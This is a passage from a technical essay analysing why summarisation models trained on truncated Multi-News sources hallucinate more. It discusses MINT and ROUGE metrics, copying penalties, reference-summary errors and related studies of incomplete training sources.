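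The samples were not really independent, because both models summarised the same 600 clusters. If some clusters are hard for any model, that difficulty affects both scores. Comparing the models cluster by cluster therefore removes some of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever practicable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found across many tests of language models that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of a paired difference was about the same as the variance of a single model's score. Here that would mean a standard error of about 1.9 points instead of 2.6.

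The improvement in this experiment is probably smaller. The judges saw one random sentence from each summary, and the two sentences drawn from a cluster will often be about different facts, so whether one fails does little to predict whether the other does. Dreyer and colleagues have released their judgements, so others can calculate the paired error. The figure of 2.6 points is slightly cautious unless the two models tended to fail on different clusters.

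A larger uncertainty comes from training. Dreyer and colleagues compared one trained model at each length. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two BART models trained on identical data would not be equally factual. Wang counts random seeds and other training choices as another source of noise. The standard error above leaves this out, since more judgements of the same two models would not reveal it. Estimating it would require several models at each length.

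### Why ROUGE hardly changes

The two models have almost the same ROUGE-L scores, 45.5 and 45.8. Both scores were strong for their time. The MN-800 score is more than five points above 40.3, an improved result that the Multi-News team had sent to Dreyer and colleagues. A researcher relying on ROUGE would have had little reason to prefer the 800-word limit.

Part of the explanation is that ROUGE gives every word the same weight, while a factual error may take up only a word or two. If the editor's sentence about the blast is the reference, a model that writes "three" instead of "two" still matches eight of the reference's nine words in order and gets a ROUGE-L of 89. A model that leaves out the death toll and writes "The blast injured fourteen people" makes no error but scores 57.

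The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much the scores should differ. Editors' sentences in Multi-News average about 26 words. If MN-500 has seven more faulty sentences per hundred than MN-800, with two wrong words in each, it has 14 more wrong words in every 2,600, or about 0.5%. Even if all 14 would otherwise have matched the reference, ROUGE-L would drop by only about half a point. Two wrong words per sentence is an assumption, and a wholly invented sentence would lower the score more. But a difference of a few tenths of a point is compatible with a serious difference in factuality.

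ROUGE also doesn't use the source, which the judges checked the summaries against. If MN-500 produces the correct death toll by chance, the number matches the reference and raises the score, even though nothing in the model's input supports it.

Another result from the 2021 version of the study shows how little ROUGE-L responds to factuality. Dreyer and colleagues made MN-800 copy less by penalising long phrases taken from the source. The share of factual sentences fell by 14 points, in a sample of 150, while ROUGE-L fell from 45.8 to 45.7.

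Other researchers have found the same weakness in ROUGE. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) cites earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which summaries with a large amount of hallucinated content could get high ROUGE scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with human judgements of 200 answers to factual questions. ROUGE-L's agreement with the human judgements was 0.14, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for a language model used as a judge. The 0.14 probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the language model disagreed. Giving short answers to questions is also a different task from writing long summaries.

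These results further weaken Fabbri and colleagues' case for short sources, which rested mainly on ROUGE-L and perplexity. Longer news sources could have made the summaries more factual even if they had not improved ROUGE scores at all.

### The explanation that Dreyer and colleagues give

Dreyer and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch between cut sources and whole summaries. The MINT scores of the references and the direction of the gap both fit this explanation.

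They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately. One test would be to trim the reference summaries to what the cut sources supported, retrain the models, and see whether the gap shrank. Another would be to give both models sources of the same length. Without such a test, other differences between the models could explain the gap. In particular, MN-500's summaries copied less from their sources than MN-800's did, and a model that copies less has more opportunities to make mistakes.

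## Is the missing text the cause, or something else?

Rewording can cause errors even when no text is missing. In the 2021 version of their study, Dreyer and colleagues generated three summaries of a Washington Post article, each with less copying than the one before. The article reported that a giant panda cub at the National Zoo made his debut on a Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The first two summaries are correct, but the third states that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

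Because MN-500 copied less than MN-800, errors of this kind could account for some or all of the seven-point gap between them. So could the shorter sources MN-500 summarised in the test. Either explanation would weaken the claim that MN-500 learned in training to hallucinate more.

### Making a model copy more or less

Dreyer and colleagues can change how much a model copies without retraining it. While the model writes, their program looks for passages that match the source word for word and multiplies the summary's probability by a penalty for each one:

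λ = 2^(−L²/h²)

L is the number of words in the copied passage, and h is a setting that determines how strict the penalty is. A passage of h words halves the probability. If h is 4, a two-word passage multiplies the probability by 0.84, a four-word passage by 0.5 and an eight-word passage by 0.06. Two separate four-word passages multiply it by 0.25, which is about four times the factor for a single eight-word passage.

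The program applies the penalty one word at a time. Extending a copied passage from three words to four multiplies the fourth word's probability by 0.74, and extending one from seven words to eight multiplies the eighth word's probability by 0.52. The model therefore becomes more likely to switch to a different word as the passage gets longer. To encourage copying, the program divides by λ instead of multiplying.

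The penalty applies only to matching words. A correct paraphrase avoids it, but so does an invented detail.

### The two models at the same level of copying

Dreyer and colleagues used four settings for each model, with 600 judged sentences per setting in the published version.

| Setting | MN-800: MINT | MN-800: factual | MN-500: MINT | MN-500: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 26.8% | 82.2% | 33.6% | 73.5% |
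| Normal | 37.0% | 73.5% | 45.9% | 66.5% |
| Weaker penalty | 56.1% | 68.5% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| Stronger penalty | 76.2% | 53.5% | 79.7% | 46.5% |

Copying clearly affects factuality. From the first row to the last, MN-800's score falls by 28.7 points and MN-500's by 27, although neither the training nor the sources changed. With a reward for copying, MN-500 is as factual as MN-800 is under normal settings.

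To remove this influence, we can compare the models at the same MINT score. Under normal settings MN-500 has a MINT of 45.9%. MN-800 has no result at that level, but it has one on either side, at 37.0% and 56.1%. Between those two points its factuality falls by 5.0 points over 19.1 points of MINT. Assuming a straight line, its factuality at 45.9% would be:

73.5 − 5.0 × (45.9 − 37.0) / 19.1 ≈ 71.2

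MN-500 scored 66.5, so about 4.7 of the seven points remain. The other 2.3 go with the difference in copying.

The remainder depends on the MINT at which we compare the models. The same calculation puts MN-800 ahead by 2.9 points at a MINT of 33.6%, 1.9 at 37.0%, 6.2 at 56.1%, 4.2 at 62.3% and 4.3 at 76.2%. Dreyer and colleagues use a trend line for each model to estimate factuality at a MINT of 50%, and get 68.9% for MN-800 and 64.4% for MN-500, a difference of 4.5 points.

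These gaps are less certain than the original seven-point gap. If the samples are independent, the 4.7-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 9. The estimate at 50% uses all eight sets of judgements, which lowers its standard error to about 1.4 points. That figure is probably too low, because all eight sets come from the same clusters.

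### The 2021 version found no difference

The first version of the study led to a different conclusion. It used 150 summaries per setting and found a larger gap under normal settings, where judges rated 82.7% of MN-800's sentences factual and 73.3% of MN-500's. But at a MINT of 50%, both models scored 70.5%, and Dreyer and colleagues described the two trend lines as almost identical. Interpolating at MN-500's normal level of copying leaves only 0.4 points of the 9.4-point gap.

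QAGS, an automatic score reported in that version, is consistent with this. It generates questions from a summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and checks whether the answers match. Under normal settings, MN-800 scored 78.3 and MN-500 scored 75.4. Interpolated to MN-500's level of copying, MN-800's score is about 74.8, slightly below MN-500's.

Taken alone, the 2021 results suggest that the heavier cut made BART copy less, which led to more errors. The published results suggest that MN-500 makes more errors even at the same level of copying. In both versions of the paper, Dreyer and colleagues attribute the gap in errors to learned hallucination, but only the published version has evidence for this beyond the difference in copying.

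The published results deserve more weight because they are based on four times as many judgements. The difference between the 2021 estimates at 50% has a standard error of at least 2.7 points, calculated as before, so a true gap of 4.5 points could have gone unnoticed. However, the versions are not independent, because the 600 clusters include the 150 from 2021.

The models' starting point also changed. In 2021, Dreyer and colleagues started from a BART already trained on CNN/Daily Mail. For the published version, they started from the general BART-large. MINT and ROUGE-L hardly changed, but under normal settings factuality was 9.2 points lower for MN-800 and 6.8 points lower for MN-500. The new starting point, the additional clusters or a different group of workers may have contributed to this. Shifts of this size are a reason for caution about a gap of four or five points between single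 models.

### Why matching on MINT may correct too much

MINT does not distinguish rewording from invention. Suppose the truncated source reads "The explosion injured fourteen workers on Monday", and a model writes "The explosion injured fourteen workers". Everything is copied, so MINT is 0%. If the model adds an invented death toll and writes "The explosion injured fourteen workers and killed three", it still hasn't reworded anything. But only 5 of the 8 words now appear in the source, along with 4 of 7 word pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four words. The longest sequence of words in the same order as the source covers 5 of the 8 words. Without smoothing, MINT rises to 47%.

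Invention itself raises a model's MINT score. If MN-500 invents more than MN-800, matching the two on MINT compares MN-500's inventions with extra rewording by MN-800, which removes some of the effect we want to measure. So even the identical trend lines from 2021 don't rule out learned invention.

The two models' MINT scores are also measured against sources of different lengths, and this difference alone changed the score of the editors' reference summaries by 5.4 points. If the same correction applied to MN-500's summaries, their MINT against the longer sources would be about 40.5%. MN-800's estimated factuality at that level is 72.6%, so the remaining gap would be about 6 points instead of 4.7. The true correction is probably smaller, because MN-500 was not given the extra 300 words and its summaries could match them only by chance.

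Finally, MN-500 may copy less because the heavier cut left less of the editors' wording in its training sources. If copying less led to more distortions like the one about the panda, the cut still caused them, though not by teaching the model to fill gaps. The seven points include these errors, whereas the matched comparison is meant to exclude them.

Sorting the errors by type would be a better test. Rewording should mostly distort facts in the source, while missing text should mostly lead to added details, such as the channel and time in the summary about *The Price Is Right*. The judges' short explanations of each failure might be enough to tell the two types apart.

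Rewording therefore explains at most part of the published gap, unless the remaining 4.5 points are due to chance in the sampling or in the training of the two models.

### A shorter source in the test

Matching on MINT does not control for the shorter sources that MN-500 had in the test, and these alone might make any model hallucinate more.

Separating the two influences requires four combinations of training length and test length. The experiment covers two.

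| | Tested on 500 words | Tested on 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 500 words | 66.5% factual | Not measured |
| Trained on 800 words | Not measured | 73.5% factual |

Call the missing result for MN-500 on longer sources *a*, and the missing result for MN-800 on shorter sources *b*. The seven-point gap can be divided as follows:

73.5 − 66.5 = (73.5 − a) + (a − 66.5)

The first bracket is the effect of training length when both models read 800 words. The second is what MN-500 gains from a longer source without any change in its training. We could make the same division with *b*, and the two need not agree. Some possible outcomes are:

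| a | b | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| About 73.5% | About 66.5% | The length of the test source explains the gap. |
| About 66.5% | About 73.5% | Training explains the gap, and MN-500's habit persists with a longer source. |
| About 70% | About 70% | Training and the test source contribute about equally. |
| About 73.5% | About 73.5% | Training on shorter sources does harm only when the test source is also short. |
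| Below 66.5% | Below 66.5% | Both models do badly with sources of an unfamiliar length. |

We would expect the fourth outcome if MN-500 had learned to guess at missing details but still used the source whenever it contained them. The first outcome would not show that truncated training is harmless, because MN-800 also trained on heavily cut articles and both models may have learned to guess to a similar extent.

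The experiment would take little work, since the two existing models would only have to summarise the same clusters at the other input length. It would not show whether the behaviour persists with complete sources, because 800 words is well under half of an average cluster. Testing that would require uncut articles and a model that can process them in full.

All the summaries should also be checked against the same text. Dreyer and colleagues do not state, in the paper or in the notes to their data, whether the nine source sentences shown to workers came from the full articles or the cut ones. If they came from the full articles, a correct guess about the missing text would pass, and the results would understate how often the models guessed. If they came from the cut articles, such a guess would fail, as the definition of hallucination requires, but workers would be checking the two models'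 summaries against different text. The same sentence, supported only by the 300 words that MN-500 did not receive, would then pass for MN-800 and fail for MN-500.

### Later studies of source length

Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, also had people judge factuality at different source lengths. They trained BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, to summarise scientific papers and US government reports, with input limits of roughly 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They estimated that these limits removed 80%, 40% and 20% of the information needed for the reference summaries. For BART on scientific papers, the share of factual sentences rose by 1.98 percentage points per 1,000 additional tokens. The other three combinations of model and dataset had smaller increases, of 0.67 to 1.03 points, which were not statistically significant. The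 sample was small, at 17 summaries per model on each dataset.

Like Dreyer and colleagues, Koh and colleagues gave each model the same input limit in training and testing, so their results do not separate the effects of truncation at each stage either. For another set of models, they replaced the opening of each document with the sentences that overlapped most with the reference summary. The references should then contain fewer unsupported statements. If missing text were the main cause of errors, these models should have made fewer, but they often made more. Koh and colleagues suggest that sentences taken out of context are harder to understand, and they found more errors in how the summaries connected one sentence with another. Supplying the missing facts may therefore not make a summary more factual if it also makes the source less coherent.

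In *Unlimiformer*, Bertsch, Alon and colleagues (2023) come closest to the four-part design, with results for three of the four combinations. Their method lets an already trained model use a source of any length. It encodes the text in overlapping chunks and stores the results. Whenever the model writes a word, each part of the network that uses the source retrieves only the stored items most relevant to it. Because this needs no retraining, they could take a small version of BART that had been trained on only the first 1,024 tokens of each document and test it on whole documents. They also trained BART on sources of up to about 16,000 tokens.

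The table gives their results for government reports and whole books. Entity recall is the share of names in the reference summary that also appear in the model's summary.

| Training source | Test source | Reports: ROUGE-1 | Books: ROUGE-1 | Books: entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 48.7 | 36.4 | 10.0 |
| Short | Full | 49.7 | 35.5 | 21.9 |
| Long | Full | 56.6 | 36.7 | 20.3 |

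For the reports, a longer test source alone raised ROUGE-1 by only 1.0 point, and longer training sources added another 6.9. For the books, the longer test source more than doubled entity recall, and longer training sources did not raise it further. Longer sources can matter more in training or in testing, depending on the material and the measure, so we cannot predict *a* for Multi-News from these results.

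They also don't measure invented content. ROUGE is insensitive to it, and entity recall rewards correct names without penalising false ones. Bertsch and colleagues noticed "a high rate of hallucination" when BART had read only the first 1,024 tokens of a book, but they did not count the errors. They report no result for a model trained on long sources and tested on short ones.

Ding and colleagues changed only the training. They compared language models trained on general texts that were often split with models trained on texts kept whole where possible. Without any specific training in summarisation, both kinds of model summarised the same news articles after seeing five examples. The models trained on fewer split texts generally did better on automatic measures of faithfulness. The exception was on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, where the two kinds of model performed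 about equally at the shorter context length of about 2,000 tokens. This suggests that incomplete training texts can matter even when the test source stays the same. But splitting general texts is different from pairing a cut article with a complete summary, and the study doesn't show how much of the Multi-News gap comes from training.

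## How much of the mismatch was there before anything was cut?

Human judges failed more than a quarter of the sentences written by MN-800, the model whose input was truncated less. Truncation may not have caused all of these failures. Some reference summaries contain statements that even the full articles don't support, and training on them also rewards a model for inventing details. For example, if the program that collected the articles saved a cookie notice instead of a news story, any details the editor took from that story were missing from the source before truncation.

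### Pages that did not download properly

Fabbri and colleagues collected more than 250,000 links to copies in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, so that others could rebuild the dataset. In *Multi-News+*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe two ways the downloads went wrong. Sometimes, instead of the article, the program saved a standard message such as a request to subscribe, Twitter's instructions for adding a location to a tweet, or the Wayback Machine's description of its own archive. At other times it downloaded the right page but saved the wrong part of it.

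One summary is about Politwoops, a website that keeps tweets deleted by politicians. The summary mentions a tweet in which John McCain mocked Vladimir Putin's tears, and several others by members of Congress. All five articles in the cluster are the same short description of the website, and that description names no politician. A model trained on this cluster has to produce the names McCain and Putin without a source, even if its input is not truncated.

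A page that failed to download has the same effect on training as a paragraph that researchers cut.

### Removing irrelevant articles with a language model

Choi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to find these pages. For each cluster, they gave it the summary, the numbered articles and three worked examples. They asked it to reason about whether each article was relevant to the summary and then list the irrelevant ones. They did this five times per cluster and took the majority answer. The total cost was about $550.

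The training set shrank from 125,417 articles to 102,057, a reduction of 18.6%. The main text of the paper gives a reduction of 17.7% for the whole dataset (27,052 of 153,091 articles). GPT-3.5 found no relevant article in 379 clusters, 304 of them in the training set, and the researchers left these clusters out.

In a manual check of 153 articles, the researchers agreed with 24 of the 26 removals and found no irrelevant article that GPT-3.5 had missed. Seventeen of the 24 were standard messages. Three volunteers also reviewed the 379 empty clusters and upheld the decision in 356 cases. One of the mistakes removed support for a reference summary about the boxer Mike Tyson losing a songbird contest in Suriname. GPT-3.5 rejected an Associated Press article on that subject, apparently because the article also mentioned a tennis exhibition.

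Choi and colleagues then trained BART and another model, T5, on the original and the cleaned data, and tested both versions of each model on the cleaned test set. BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 48.6 to 49.2 and its ROUGE-L from 24.1 to 24.4. T5 gained about 0.3 points on each. The researchers did not have people judge the factuality of the new summaries, and ROUGE is too insensitive to invented details to show whether training on cleaned data made them more factual.

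Even a factuality test might have shown little change, because deleting a cookie notice doesn't restore the article it replaced. The statements the editor took from that article remain in the reference summary without support. Apart from leaving out 304 clusters (0.7% of the training set), the cleaning hardly changes how well the articles support the references.

Removing useless pages frees some space when the source has to be cut. Vogler, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Unsupervised Masking Objective for Abstractive Multi-Document News Summarization*, also found Multi-News noisy, and they used the same equal-shares rule with a limit of 500 tokens. Under this rule, adding a 60-word notice to a cluster of two long articles reduces each article's share from 250 words to 220. Vogler and colleagues deleted very short articles, pages of tweet links and near-duplicates, which reduced the training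 set from about 45,000 clusters to 42,000.

The 18.6% is a share of articles, so it doesn't measure how many statements in the reference summaries lack support. If one article is irrelevant, the others can still fully support the summary.

### Words that the articles do not contain

A simple way to look for unsupported content is to measure how much of the wording in the reference summaries does not appear in the full articles. Fabbri and colleagues found that 17.8% of single words, 57.1% of word pairs and 82.3% of four-word sequences were absent from the articles. The figures for CNN/Daily Mail are similar, at 19.5%, 56.9% and 82.8%.

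Most absent word pairs probably come from paraphrase. Suppose the source says "The explosion killed two workers", and compare two possible summary sentences:

| Summary sentence | Words absent from the source | Word pairs absent | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers died in the blast | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| The explosion killed three workers | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | No |

The correct sentence has more new wording than the false one. In a real cluster of 2,000 words, "three" probably occurs somewhere, so the false sentence might not add to the count of absent words.

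*The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much editors paraphrase. Trained crowd workers matched each statement in 100 Multi-News reference summaries to the article passages with the same information. These passages contained only 54.2% of the matched statements' words and 32.3% of their word pairs, so about two thirds of the word pairs were missing from those passages even though the articles supported the statements. This comparison is stricter than Fabbri and colleagues' because it uses only the matching passages, and some of the missing pairs will occur elsewhere in the articles. Still, paraphrase alone could plausibly account for most of the 57.1%.

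MINT, the combined score of abstractiveness, has the same weakness. *CCSUM* (Jiang and Dreyer, 2024) reports a MINT of 65.6% for the Multi-News references, apparently measured against the full articles. Dreyer and colleagues found 72.8% against sources cut to 800 words and 78.2% against those cut to 500. Most of the unmatched wording was therefore there before the cut, but the same may not be true of the unsupported facts.

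### How people rated the reference summaries

Jiang and Dreyer obtained more direct evidence by having people check reference summaries against the articles. They randomly chose 1,000 examples from each of several news datasets. Three qualified Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary as having no factual error, a minor one or a major one, and the researchers used the median rating. A statement that the articles didn't support counted as an error even if it was true.

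| Dataset | No error | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 86.7% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Newsroom | 78.9% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Multi-News | 71.3% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| XSum | 50.3% | 35.4% | 14.3% |
| CCSum | 94.9% | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Newsroom takes its summaries from descriptions in the code of news web pages. CCSum, Jiang and Dreyer's own dataset, uses the first sentence of one article as the summary of another article about the same event. They kept only about 1% of the possible pairs, using filters they had tuned on human ratings of factual errors, so a good result was to be expected.

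One of the major errors is in XSum's summary of a BBC article about the retailer Dixons Carphone. The summary reports a 21% jump in profits, but the article gives only the amount of the profit.

Multi-News has the highest rate of major errors, and 28.7% of its summaries have an error of some kind. This figure isn't directly comparable to MN-800's failure rate of 26.5%, because Jiang and Dreyer's workers rated whole summaries, while MN-800's judges rated single sentences. Multi-News summaries average about ten sentences, so each has many chances to contain an error. The share of unsupported reference sentences would be about 3% if each faulty summary had one faulty sentence, and 29% if every sentence in those summaries were faulty, as is nearly the case for Politwoops. The true share must be between the two, and is probably well below 29%, since almost half of the faulty summaries had only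 minor errors.

The workers may also have made mistakes. A program highlighted relevant sentences in the articles for them, but in a long cluster they could still have missed the evidence for a correct statement. They could also have accepted an invented detail because the rest of the sentence was familiar.

### Invented facts in BART's summaries

Johner, Jana and Biemann (2021), in *Error Analysis of using BART for Multi-Document Summarization*, trained BART on Multi-News and read 50 randomly selected summaries it produced. At least 4 contained made-up facts in otherwise coherent text. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for this 8% rate runs from about 3% to 19%.

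One of the four was about the actor Pierce Brosnan selling his painting of Bob Dylan for $1.4 million. BART falsely added that Dylan had died in 2013. The summary still got a ROUGE-1 of 67.6, far above the model's average of 40.6. Johner and colleagues say such errors are especially hard to spot because the surrounding facts are correct.

Several things could have caused this error:

- The articles may mention someone else who died in 2013, and BART may have confused the two people.
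- BART reads at most 1,024 tokens, so training on longer clusters may have taught it to supply biographical details that were in the missing text.
- It may have learned the same habit from reference summaries that even the full articles don't support.
- The date may come from the general text that BART read before it was trained to summarise.

Reading the articles about the painting could confirm or rule out the first explanation. It could not distinguish between the others, because they concern what happened in training and could all produce the same sentence. Counting invented facts therefore measures how often a model invents them but does not identify the cause. Johner and colleagues noticed that some reference summaries contain information found in none of the source articles, although their example comes from CNN/Daily Mail and they did not try to separate the causes.

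### Dividing the mismatch between its causes

Content that was already unsupported before truncation affected MN-500 and MN-800 alike, so it cannot by itself explain the seven-point gap between them. It may have caused some of the failures common to both, but no published figure shows how many, so we can't attribute all, or even most, of MN-800's 26.5% to truncation.

To find out how much of the mismatch truncation created, people could check every reference sentence twice, once against the full articles and once against the cut ones. They should first split the sentences into separate statements, since one sentence may contain both a supported fact and an unsupported one. For 100 statements, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

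| | Cut to 800 words | Cut to 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cut source | 75 | 65 |
| Supported only by the full articles | 15 | 25 |
| Supported by neither | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the mismatch due to truncation | 15 of 25 (60%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |

The number of statements supported by neither source is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on the cut. *MiRANews* (2021) similarly separated claims supported by a main article from those found only in related articles. Wolhandler and colleagues leave out statements that no article supports, and measure the coverage of part of a source as a share of the full source's coverage. In the example, that gives 75 of 90 statements at 800 words and 65 of 90 at 500.

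Truncation may affect a typical cluster less than the averages suggest. Jiang and Dreyer give a median length of 1,289 words, well below the average of about 2,100, which is raised by a few very long clusters. A limit of 800 words keeps 62% of a median cluster, and a limit of 500 keeps 39%. A quarter of the clusters have no more than 798 words, so the 800-word limit leaves them whole, and any unsupported statement in their reference summaries must have another cause.

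Ernst and colleagues have already marked where the articles support each matched statement, so researchers could apply the two cuts to those 100 clusters and count the statements that lose all their support. Of the 1,332 matched statements, the 577 (43%) with only one supporting passage are the most vulnerable. Researchers could not use these data to count the statements supported by neither source, because the annotators expected to find a match for every statement and did not count the exceptions.

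These counts depend on how well people search for evidence. In *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020), an earlier study by Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, crowd workers found 76% of the matches that an expert had found. Suppose a statement has one supporting passage in the kept text and another in the cut text, and a worker misses each with a probability of 24%. The worker will find only the passage in the cut text 18% of the time (0.76 × 0.24), and the statement will wrongly be counted as having lost its support through truncation. A second person could reduce this error by reading all of the kept text, which is only 500 or 800 words long.

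Automatic checks are not yet a safe substitute for human ones. Jiang and Dreyer also scored the references with a program that estimates whether the source supports a summary. The Multi-News references averaged 0.08 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for CNN/Daily Mail, although people had found no error in 71.3% of the Multi-News summaries.

To find out how many of a model's errors each cause produces, researchers would have to retrain the model, even if they had perfectly sorted the unsupported statements in the reference summaries by cause. They would train it once without the statements that lost their support when the input was truncated, once without those the full articles never supported, and once with the same number of supported statements removed, in case shorter references alone make a model invent less.

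## Does the same thing happen in other training with incomplete sources?

Checking every reference summary in Multi-News against both the full and the truncated text, then retraining without the unsupported pairs, would be a lot of work. In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) did most of this for headlines, which are much shorter.

### Headlines written from whole articles

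Researchers who train headline models on the Gigaword news collection usually give them only the first sentence of each article, about 31 words out of an average of 478. The journalist who wrote the headline had the whole article. A similar Japanese collection includes only the first three sentences of each article, about a quarter of the text, because the full articles would cost much more.

For each language, Matsumaru and colleagues had three people judge 1,000 pairs of texts and headlines on whether the text supported the headline. A headline passed if at least two of the three said it did.

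| | Supported by the opening | Supported by the full article |
|---|---|---|
| English (first sentence) | 70.3% | 92.8% |
| Japanese (first three sentences) | 61.4% | 94.2% |

In English, 29.7% of headlines are not fully supported by the article's opening, and 7.2% are not fully supported even by the full article. Cutting the article to its opening therefore accounts for about three quarters of the unsupported headlines (22.5 of 29.7 percentage points). In Japanese, it accounts for 85%. These shares don't apply to Multi-News, where the truncation is less severe but the summaries are about thirty times as long.

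Models trained on such pairs make the kind of guess the derivation predicts. An August 2009 article opens by reporting that home sales rose as buyers hurried to use a tax credit that "expires this fall". A model's headline put the rise in November. Another model was given a sentence saying that Tokyo stocks had risen, and it added that the dollar was lower against the yen. The two often go together, but the sentence didn't mention the dollar.

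Matsumaru and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise unsupported headlines and used it to remove 29% of the English training pairs and about half of the Japanese ones. They replaced the lost pairs by generating new headlines for the discarded openings. One person judged 109 headlines from each model. In English, truthful headlines rose from 84 (77.1%) to 93 (85.3%), and in Japanese from 98 to 101.

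The English gain of 8.3 points has a standard error of about 5.3, so it could be chance. The classifier's ratings of 10,000 English headlines show a clearer rise, from 85.8% to 93.6% supported. But the same classifier had chosen the training data, so the new model may have learned to produce the kinds of unsupported headlines that the classifier misses. ROUGE-1 hardly changed (35.80 and 35.85).

Both headline models read the same openings in the test, so a shorter test source can't explain the difference between them, as it might for MN-500 and MN-800. Given a sentence about suspected Muslim militants who had killed five men in a village patrol, the original model added "in Kashmir", but the reference headline placed the shooting in southern Egypt. The retrained model gave no location.

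More copying may explain part of the improvement, because the retrained model's headlines shared more words with their sources. The filter also removed headlines that even the full article didn't support, so the cut alone doesn't explain the gain. Neither model read full articles, so the experiment is evidence about guessing from a cut source, not about carry-over.

### Facts that only a related article contains

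A source can be incomplete even without truncation. *MiRANews* uses clusters from newser.com, as Multi-News does, but the task is to summarise one main article. The reference summary is the short description that the publisher put in the web page's code. The other articles in the cluster, an average of 1.7 per example, serve as extra material.

The paper's main result is that 27.67% of the facts in the reference summaries are better grounded in the related articles than in the main one. The researchers used a program to split each summary into statements of who did what to whom. They then scored how similar in meaning each statement was to those in the articles, and counted it if its closest match was in a related article. The main article may still contain the fact in a less similar form, so 27.67% is not the share of facts missing from the main article.

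The researchers also read 30 examples by hand. In the reference summaries they found about ten claims that only the related articles supported, and about ten more that none of the articles supported but that were true. They then counted similar claims in summaries by four versions of BART:

| What BART read | False additions | True additions from general knowledge | Claims found only in related articles | Distortions of the main article |
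|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main article only | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Main article and the openings of related ones | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Main article and automatically selected sentences | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sentences selected with the help of the reference | 3 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

With only the main article, BART added ten claims that no article supported, seven of them false. It never added a fact that appeared only in the related articles. When it was given those articles too, it mostly added details they supported instead of inventing claims.

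The abstract of *MiRANews* reports a 55% reduction in hallucinations. This matches the last row, where false additions and distortions together fall from 11 to 5. But the sentences in that version were chosen by comparing them with the reference summary, which isn't available for a new article. Adding the openings of the related articles instead resulted in only 2 errors, although it required cutting the main article to 500 words. These differences are rough, since there were only 30 summaries per version. An automatic score of how well the articles support the summaries was also higher with the openings added (0.86 against 0.81), while ROUGE-1 fell slightly.

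The articles and editors' links come from the same website as Multi-News, so the material is very similar. The experiment is less informative about training because, as with MN-500 and MN-800, each version of BART was trained and tested on the same kind of input. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers would have had to include the related articles when testing the model trained without them.

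### Documents broken up in pretraining

Ding and colleagues compared language models trained on more and less broken-up texts, and gave them complete sources in the test. This makes the comparison the closest we have to a direct test of whether the effects of training on incomplete texts carry over.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of general text. Training is most efficient when all sequences have the same length, so developers usually join the documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals, for example every 2,048 tokens. Many cuts fall in the middle of a document. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article about an earthquake that ends with a summary. If a cut separates the summary from the rest of the article, the model has to predict "Monday morning" in the summary without the earlier text that gives the time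 of the earthquake.

Their alternative, best-fit packing, splits a document only if it is longer than a sequence. It then sorts the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it. In their illustration, five documents (A to E) have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and a sequence holds 8.

| Sequence | Joining and splitting | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
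| 1 | First 8 tokens of A | First 8 tokens of A |
| 2 | Last 6 of A, first 2 of B | All of B |
| 3 | Last 5 of B, first 3 of C | Last 6 of A, all of D |
| 4 | Last 2 of C, all of D and E | All of C and E |

Joining and splitting the documents breaks A, B and C, while packing breaks only A, which is too long to fit in one sequence. Packing needs no more sequences than joining and splitting in this example, and on the real collections it increased the number of sequences by less than 0.01%.

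#### The toy process

Ding and colleagues analyse sequences of zeros and ones to show how broken documents could harm a model that later reads complete ones. A coin flip decides the first token. Each later token copies the first with probability p and is otherwise its opposite. Model A trains on whole sequences, and Model B trains on sequences whose first token has been split off. Both models then predict the next token in a complete sequence.

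Suppose p is 0.9 and the sequence begins 0, 1. Model A has learned that the first token determines the rest, so it gives 0 a probability of 0.9. Model B treats both tokens as imperfect copies of an original it can't see. Since one copy is 0 and the other is 1, Model B gives each value a probability of 0.5. The first token is in Model B's input, but the model gives it no more weight than any other token.

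The difference is usually smaller than this. After a single 0, model A gives another 0 a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.82, so model B's average loss is about 8% higher. As the sequence goes on, model B can infer the original from the majority of the copies, and its disadvantage disappears.

The toy process does not prove that carry-over occurs in real models, because model B never trains on an unbroken sequence. Real pretraining includes many unbroken documents, so a model could learn to tell them from fragments and handle each correctly.

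#### What happened in real models

Ding and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with joining and splitting and the other with packing. The text models had 13 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, with a sequence length of either 2,048 or 8,192. The code models had 7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, with a length of 2,048.

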